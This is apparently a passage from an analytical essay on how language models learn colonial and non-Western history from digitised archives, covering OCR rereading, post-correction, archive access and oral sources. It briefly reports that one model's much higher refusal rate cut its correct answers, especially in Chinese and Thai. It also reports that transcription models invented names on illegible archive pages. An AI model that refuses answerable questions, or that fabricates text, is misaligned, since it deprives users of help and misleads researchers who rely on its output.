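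Teaching a model to decline questions can also reduce its right answers, and the effect may vary by language. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 38.8% of questions, up from 17.8% for Opus 4.6. Wrong answers fell from 34.1% to 21.7%, but right answers also fell, from 48.1% to 39.5%. A combined score that penalises both wrong answers and refusals rose for questions in Portuguese and Indonesian but fell from 43.9 to 11.3 in Chinese and from 51.0 to 16.9 in Thai. More refusals in Chinese and Thai would explain the drop, though the published scores don't separate refusals by language, and the versions may differ in other ways.

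Post-training also affects how much of its stored history a model can recall. When Luo and colleagues asked the history model talkie about events before its cut-off, it gave a correct account with the right year for 2.9% of them as a base model and 34.5% after instruction tuning. A weak base model can therefore make an archive look less informative than it is. Tuning can also bring in modern attitudes, since developers often use modern models to write or grade the training examples. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in their 1913 model by building every reply in its examples from old documents, including speeches from British parliamentary debates. They warn that modern values could still have leaked in and would be hard to detect.

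The evidence on whose account a model repeats is more mixed. The tuned BLOOMZ was much less biased on BorderLines than BLOOM, and a single instruction to answer as a peacekeeper halved GPT-4's bias. But tuning made the larger BLOOM model less accurate about who controls a territory, lowering its English score from 58.4 to 50.3. The slant that Llama 2 picked up from Chinese state media remained after tuning in English, and commercial models still give different answers in different languages after much more extensive tuning.

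Tuning can change a model's wording about the tax revolt of 1924 more easily than the facts it gives. A developer could train the model to write "protesters" instead of "agitators" and to mention that colonial sources are partial. The number of dead would still come from the district officer's report if that was the only count in the corpus. A well-tuned model could attribute the figure to him, but only if its training text had kept the number with its source.

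## Can rereading scans and opening more archives close the gap?

Each of the three positions implies a different remedy. If transcription errors matter most, developers should reread old scans with better software. If selection matters most, libraries should scan and release more. If the sceptics are right, neither would change much, and the money would be better spent paying historians to write. Rereading is now cheap and works well on European print, though it introduces a new kind of error. Opening archives could make much more material available, but it is slow and expensive, and often requires someone else's permission.

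### Rereading old scans

In August 2026, FineBooks, a joint project of the AI company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, tested whether open models can read old books well enough to replace the text libraries already have. It ran 14 models on 2,165 pages from six natural-history volumes in English, French, German and Latin. The best, dots.mocr, read with 97.6% accuracy, a character error rate (CER) of about 2.4%. In *FineBooks*, Majstorovic and van Strien put the cost of the leading models at a few cents to a few dollars per thousand pages.

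At three dollars per thousand pages, $100,000 would reread about 33 million pages. The same money would scan 200,000 new pages at 50 cents each, which ProQuest gave as its average cost of digitisation. The Center for Research Libraries released 400,000 pages of African newspapers as images, and reading them would cost about $1,200 at the price for books. Newspaper pages hold far more text than book pages, but even at twenty times the price, reading them would cost $24,000. The cost of computing probably isn't what keeps these newspapers out of training corpora.

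The earlier example of a local event with 50 printed mentions shows how much rereading might help. If errors are independent, cutting the character error rate from 10% to 2.4% raises an 11-letter name's chance of being read correctly from 31% to 77%. The example also assumes that 90% of the cleaner pages pass the quality filter, up from half.

| Remedy | Share scanned | Share kept by filters | Share with the name legible | Usable mentions |
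|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| Reread the scanned pages | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 7 |
| Scan every page, same OCR | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 35 |

Rereading does almost as well as scanning everything, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but that result depends on a fifth of the pages already being available. Only 4.6% of the known Arabic periodicals from before 1930 have been scanned. If 4.6% of pages are available, rereading gives 1.6 usable mentions, while scanning every located title and using the new software on all of them gives about 5.

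These figures use an error rate from a FineBooks test of books in ordinary Roman type. The test left out newspapers, handwriting, Fraktur (a Gothic type) and all non-Latin scripts, where error rates vary enormously. FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* also warns that six books are too few to distinguish between models with similar scores, and that some models that read full pages well output text that isn't there on nearly empty ones.

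Gardella and colleagues tested dots.mocr on a harder source, 175 microfilmed pages from the archive of Uruguay's dictatorship. The median CER was 4.5% and the mean was 10.4%. The two studies score spelling and punctuation differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. At a CER of 4.5%, an 11-letter name would be transcribed correctly about 60% of the time.

For scripts outside the FineBooks test, someone usually has to train a model first. Semnani and colleagues did this with historical pages, and their small model beat larger commercial ones. Scholars of individual languages are also training models. The Digital Orientalist's *Further Public Syriac HTR Transkribus Models* (2026) describes new public models for reading handwritten Syriac, a literary language of Middle Eastern Christians. The first such model had come out less than two years earlier. Training these models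 takes people who can read the script and have time to transcribe pages.

FineBooks plans to reread about 200,000 public-domain items from the Biodiversity Heritage Library and release the text. Natural history is very different from colonial politics, but researchers could use the release to test how well models learn rare facts, a test the talkie team did not report. They could train identical small models on the old and new text, then ask about naturalists whom only one or two books mention. They could run the same test on local politicians using the Boston newspapers, which already exist in an older and a newer transcription.

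### Errors that look like correct text

Older OCR software tends to make errors that are easy to spot. Vision-language models (VLMs) rely partly on their knowledge of language to decide what a page probably contains. This helps them read a smudged letter, but it can also lead them to replace the text on the page with more common wording.

*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared TrOCR, a program built only to read text, with Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on eighteenth-century English print. After further training on the same set of about 195,000 images of single lines, Qwen had a character error rate of 0.60% and TrOCR 1.05% on about 10,000 lines from other books. Qwen also did better on black-and-white scans, the kind that most microfilm produces, with an error rate of 0.77% against 1.46% for TrOCR.

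Some of Qwen's remaining errors are hard to notice:

| Printed text | Qwen's transcription |
|---|---|
| rigorously enforced | merely enforced |
| Groans of the Britains | Gentleman of the Britains |
| the revolting barons are subdued | the revolted barons are subdued |
| Antient history | Ancient history |
| imploy their thoughts | employ their thoughts |

The first error reverses the meaning of a statement about how strictly someone applied a rule. The second hides a fifth-century appeal for Roman military help. TrOCR, by contrast, turned "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards", which no reader would trust. The difference is one of degree, since many of TrOCR's errors were also real words, and the two models did not clearly differ in their overall share of such errors. Vesalainen and colleagues think the VLM's lower error rate may be worth the risk if editors know what to look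 for.

The last two rows matter less for political facts, since a model that learns "Ancient" for "Antient" loses no information about the event. But the same modernising of spelling might change "Djidjelli", the colonial spelling of an Algerian port, to "Jijel". That would help a model link the page to other text about the town, though it would make the page a less faithful copy of the source. Modernised spelling is a bigger problem for history language models, whose makers want the language of the period.

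The failures on the Uruguayan pages were more serious. Some VLMs added people to lists of names, even where the list was clearly legible, and replaced one person's name or one country with another. Gardella and colleagues told the models that accepted free-form instructions to mark unreadable passages and not to invent text, but most still wrote plausible words for a patch with no readable text. One model, Surya, tended to read unclear Spanish words as English ones. Human rights investigators use this archive, and an extra name in one of its lists could mislead them more than a missing one.

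The averages on these pages also obscure occasional severe failures. Qwen 3.6, a newer model, had the best median CER, at 1.7%, but a mean of 11.2%, because it transcribed most pages almost perfectly and failed badly on a few. Its mean was worse than the 10.2% of DocTR, an older kind of program. Developers can find pages where the model stopped halfway or repeated itself by checking for length and repetition, but an invented name in a fluent sentence would pass every filter described so far.

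*Reading or Guessing?* (2026) found similar evidence in non-Latin scripts when it compared VLMs with two older programs on printed Arabic books and editions of Ancient Greek. Neither kind of software was clearly more accurate overall, but the VLMs more often replaced a word with another real word. When the researchers altered characters in the text, every VLM reproduced the altered text less faithfully than either older program did. A VLM may treat a rare personal name as a misspelled common word, so names from thinly documented places could be at particular risk, though the study did not test names separately.

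Reading a page more than once can catch some of these errors. *Where the Readings Disagree* (Mattingly, 2026) describes a small program that has a model read a handwritten page five times and highlights the words on which the readings differ. Comparing different models could also work, since the models that invented words for the unreadable Uruguayan patch invented different ones. Five readings at FineBooks' prices would still cost only a few cents to perhaps fifteen or twenty dollars per thousand book pages. Repeated readings would miss any mistake the model makes every time, which probably includes much of the modernised spelling.

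### Correcting text without the page

Some libraries can't easily reread their scans because the images are scattered or the libraries lack the staff to process millions of them. The alternative is post-correction, in which a language model repairs the old OCR text without seeing the page.

With enough preparation, language models can correct OCR errors very well. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, ran a contest on English, French and German books and newspapers. The winning system cut the character error rate from 2.26% to 0.50%, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The French national library and the AI company Mistral built it by further training a model on about 80 billion tokens from the library's pre-1900 holdings, together with other multilingual text. They then tuned it on about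 10,000 examples and added a checking step that sent suspicious corrections back for another try.

Few non-Western languages have nearly that much old text in digital form. The French library's share alone was more than 200 times the size of the text in any sub-Saharan African language in Common Corpus. The contest also left out passages with a character error rate above 15%, and the worst pages of a colonial newspaper might well exceed that.

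Without such preparation, results depend heavily on the language. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to correct the OCR of 200 short passages each in English and Finnish. The table shows how much three of the models reduced the CER. A negative figure means the model added errors.

| Model | English | Finnish |
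|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.7% | −47.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 35.6% | −19.1% |

All six open models made the Finnish text worse, and Kanerva and colleagues concluded that prompting them to correct Finnish was not yet practical. GPT-4o made a small gain, but only because the team counted *w* and *v* as the same letter. Old Finnish print often has *w* where modern Finnish has *v*, so the model's modern spellings would otherwise have counted as errors and its score would have been −10.1%.

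Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are much stronger. But *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) found similarly poor results for Marathi, which has more than 80 million speakers, compared with about five million for Finnish. Results seem to depend on how much of a language's text the model learned from, rather than on how many people speak it. Yoruba and Amharic also have many speakers and little digital text, so correction would probably work poorly for them too, though no test here covers them.

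Results for English also vary. In *CLOCR-C*, Bourne (2025) cut the CER of nineteenth-century English periodicals by more than 60% with the best model he tried. Describing the publication's background to the model improved the result, while a misleading description made it worse. This could matter for archives with bad catalogues, such as the one in Jerusalem that gave the wrong city for a Turkish newspaper. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports a CER of 1.53% on historical newspapers from combining OCR with a strong language model, but smaller models added text that was not in the original and raised the error rate.

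Post-correction works best on people and places the model has already read about, because the model repairs a damaged word by predicting what the word is likely to be. It could probably restore "Bismaick" to "Bismarck" easily, but it couldn't get from "Siisseî" to "Saisset" without knowing who governed New Caledonia. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found no systematic gain from correction and describes a model changing the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". The researchers blame the scarcity of historical names, old terms and Latin in the model's training text. Since rereading scans now costs so little, post-correction makes most sense where the page images are missing or out of reach.

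In 2024 the company Pleias released *Post-OCR-Correction*, a billion words of English, French, German and Italian text that a language model had corrected. A developer who trains a new model on such text also trains it on the correcting model's guesses.

### Opening more archives

Rereading scans and correcting their text can't add a newspaper that nobody has scanned, but several programmes are adding new material on a large scale. India's National Mission for Manuscripts began cataloguing and photographing the country's manuscripts in 2003. In its 2025 budget, the government announced a bigger effort, the Gyan Bharatam Mission, meant to cover more than ten million manuscripts.

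However, software still has to turn photographs of manuscripts into text. In tests, models read handwritten Sanskrit badly and could not read Modi, the script of Maratha records, at all. Many of the manuscripts are also religious, medical or literary works. Until someone trains software to read the manuscripts, the mission could greatly enlarge the written record of India available online and still add little to what models learn about, say, Maratha tax officials.

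The British Library's Endangered Archives Programme, which the charity Arcadia has funded since 2004, pays teams to photograph records at risk of loss. It has supported hundreds of projects in about 90 countries. The originals stay in their country, a local institution keeps one set of copies, and the British Library holds another. This arrangement proved useful after a cyberattack in October 2023 made the library's online copies unavailable for months, because the local sets remained in place.

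The Qatar Digital Library, a partnership between Qatar's national library and the British Library, has put about two million pages online since 2014. Much of the material comes from the India Office Records, the files of the British officials who dealt with the Gulf's rulers. A model trained on these records would learn much more about Gulf politics, but mostly as British officials saw it.

The newest tools also tend to go where digitisation is already advanced. *Transforming Historical Newspaper Research and Preservation Through AI* (2026) describes itself as a global survey, but it chose its cases from projects with detailed public documentation in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. Its main examples are the large newspaper collections of the United States, Europe, Britain and New Zealand, plus the Chinese Text Project. A project like the one at Ibadan, which had a small team and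 laptops that broke, would struggle to meet the selection criteria.

Opening archives can help even if the sceptics are right, because a historian who finds a newspaper from Hama online can write an article about the riots of 1910, and a model can learn from that article. This route is slow and depends on historians with the time and language skills to do the work.

### Who controls the copies

Faster scanning alone can't open up archives that document state violence. The Uruguayan archive that Gardella and colleagues used has more than three million pages. Uruguay's national human rights institution authorised the public release of 175, after a manual check that excluded sensitive personal information. The researchers also ran models only on their own computers, so that no page images went to an outside company, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. For such records, better open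 models may help more than a better commercial chatbot, because they are the only ones the archive's guardians would allow to process the pages.

A copy abroad can keep an archive available if its own government restricts access. In 2005 investigators found the records of Guatemala's former National Police, some 80 million pages, many from the years of the civil war. The University of Texas put a digital copy of about ten million pages online in 2011. In 2019 Guatemala's interior minister talked of restricting access and threatened legal action against foreign institutions with copies. The minister appealed to sovereignty over national records, a reasonable principle in general. But the police had taken part in abductions and killings, and people searching for missing relatives had good reason to want a copy that the government couldn't withdraw.

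Elsewhere, foreign control has kept records from the people they describe. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans who had suffered in British detention camps in the 1950s, the British government admitted to holding about 8,800 files that officials had removed from 37 colonies around independence. The files are now open to anyone at the National Archives in London, but a historian in Nairobi has to pay to travel there. Scanning them would solve part of that problem, but it wouldn't settle who should own the originals or on what terms a company may use the scans.

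Some communities object to AI training itself. In the best-known case, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, worked with volunteers to record and label hours of Māori speech, built its own speech-recognition tools and declined to give the data to outside companies. When OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose training data included Māori, Te Hiku Media objected that outsiders would profit from a language that colonial schools had punished children for speaking, and would sell the result back to Māori. Obasola and Usman make a similar argument about the Yoruba newspapers at Ibadan.

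If African libraries withhold their newspapers while archives in London and Lisbon release their files, models will learn more of the colonial officials' side. A library can instead license its text to local developers, charge foreign companies, or let historians search a collection without releasing it in bulk. These terms would be hard to enforce against developers who scrape library websites and keep their training text secret. A small university library has much less power to object than the publishers now suing Google, so it can really control only whether the files go online at all.

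### Records that no remedy can supply

Some gaps would remain even if every surviving page were online and perfectly transcribed. British officials burned many files before leaving their colonies rather than pass them to the new governments. Nobody has located 84% of early Arabic periodicals, and a large part of these may be gone because no one kept copies. The best hope of recovering any of their text is a stray copy in private hands or a quotation in another document.

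Other societies kept their political history mainly in speech. In the Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries’ languages alive*, Sebastián Auyanet, who leads a project at the Paraguayan news outlet El Surti, calls Guaraní "an oral, unwritten language". El Surti is collecting recordings of Guaraní through public events and Mozilla's Common Voice platform so that AI systems can understand its speakers. In Nigeria, The Republic is training a speech model on Pidgin, Hausa and Swahili.

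Auyanet's description of Guaraní is too strong. A Jesuit published a Guaraní dictionary in 1639, and Paraguay's government printed a newspaper in the language during the war of the 1860s. The mistake is easy to make about a language with so little text online, but it might lead an archivist to stop looking for sources. Written sources in such languages are often few, and many come from missionaries or the state, but a small scanning project could make them available.

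Speech data of this sort teaches a model to understand a language, but it teaches the model what happened in a particular district only if the speakers talk about it. For political history, the useful recordings are interviews and performances of oral tradition, which historians and broadcasters have been making for decades. Many of these tapes have not been digitised or transcribed. Speech recognition would introduce its own errors in names, and using the tapes would raise the same questions about consent, since a person who told a researcher in 1970 about a family quarrel over a chieftaincy did not agree to have it in a chatbot.

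New interviews can still add something, but the chance to interview people who lived through the colonial period is almost gone. A child of ten at the time of a tax revolt in 1924 would be 112 now. Interviewers can record only what that child told the next generation, to compare with whatever the district officer wrote down.
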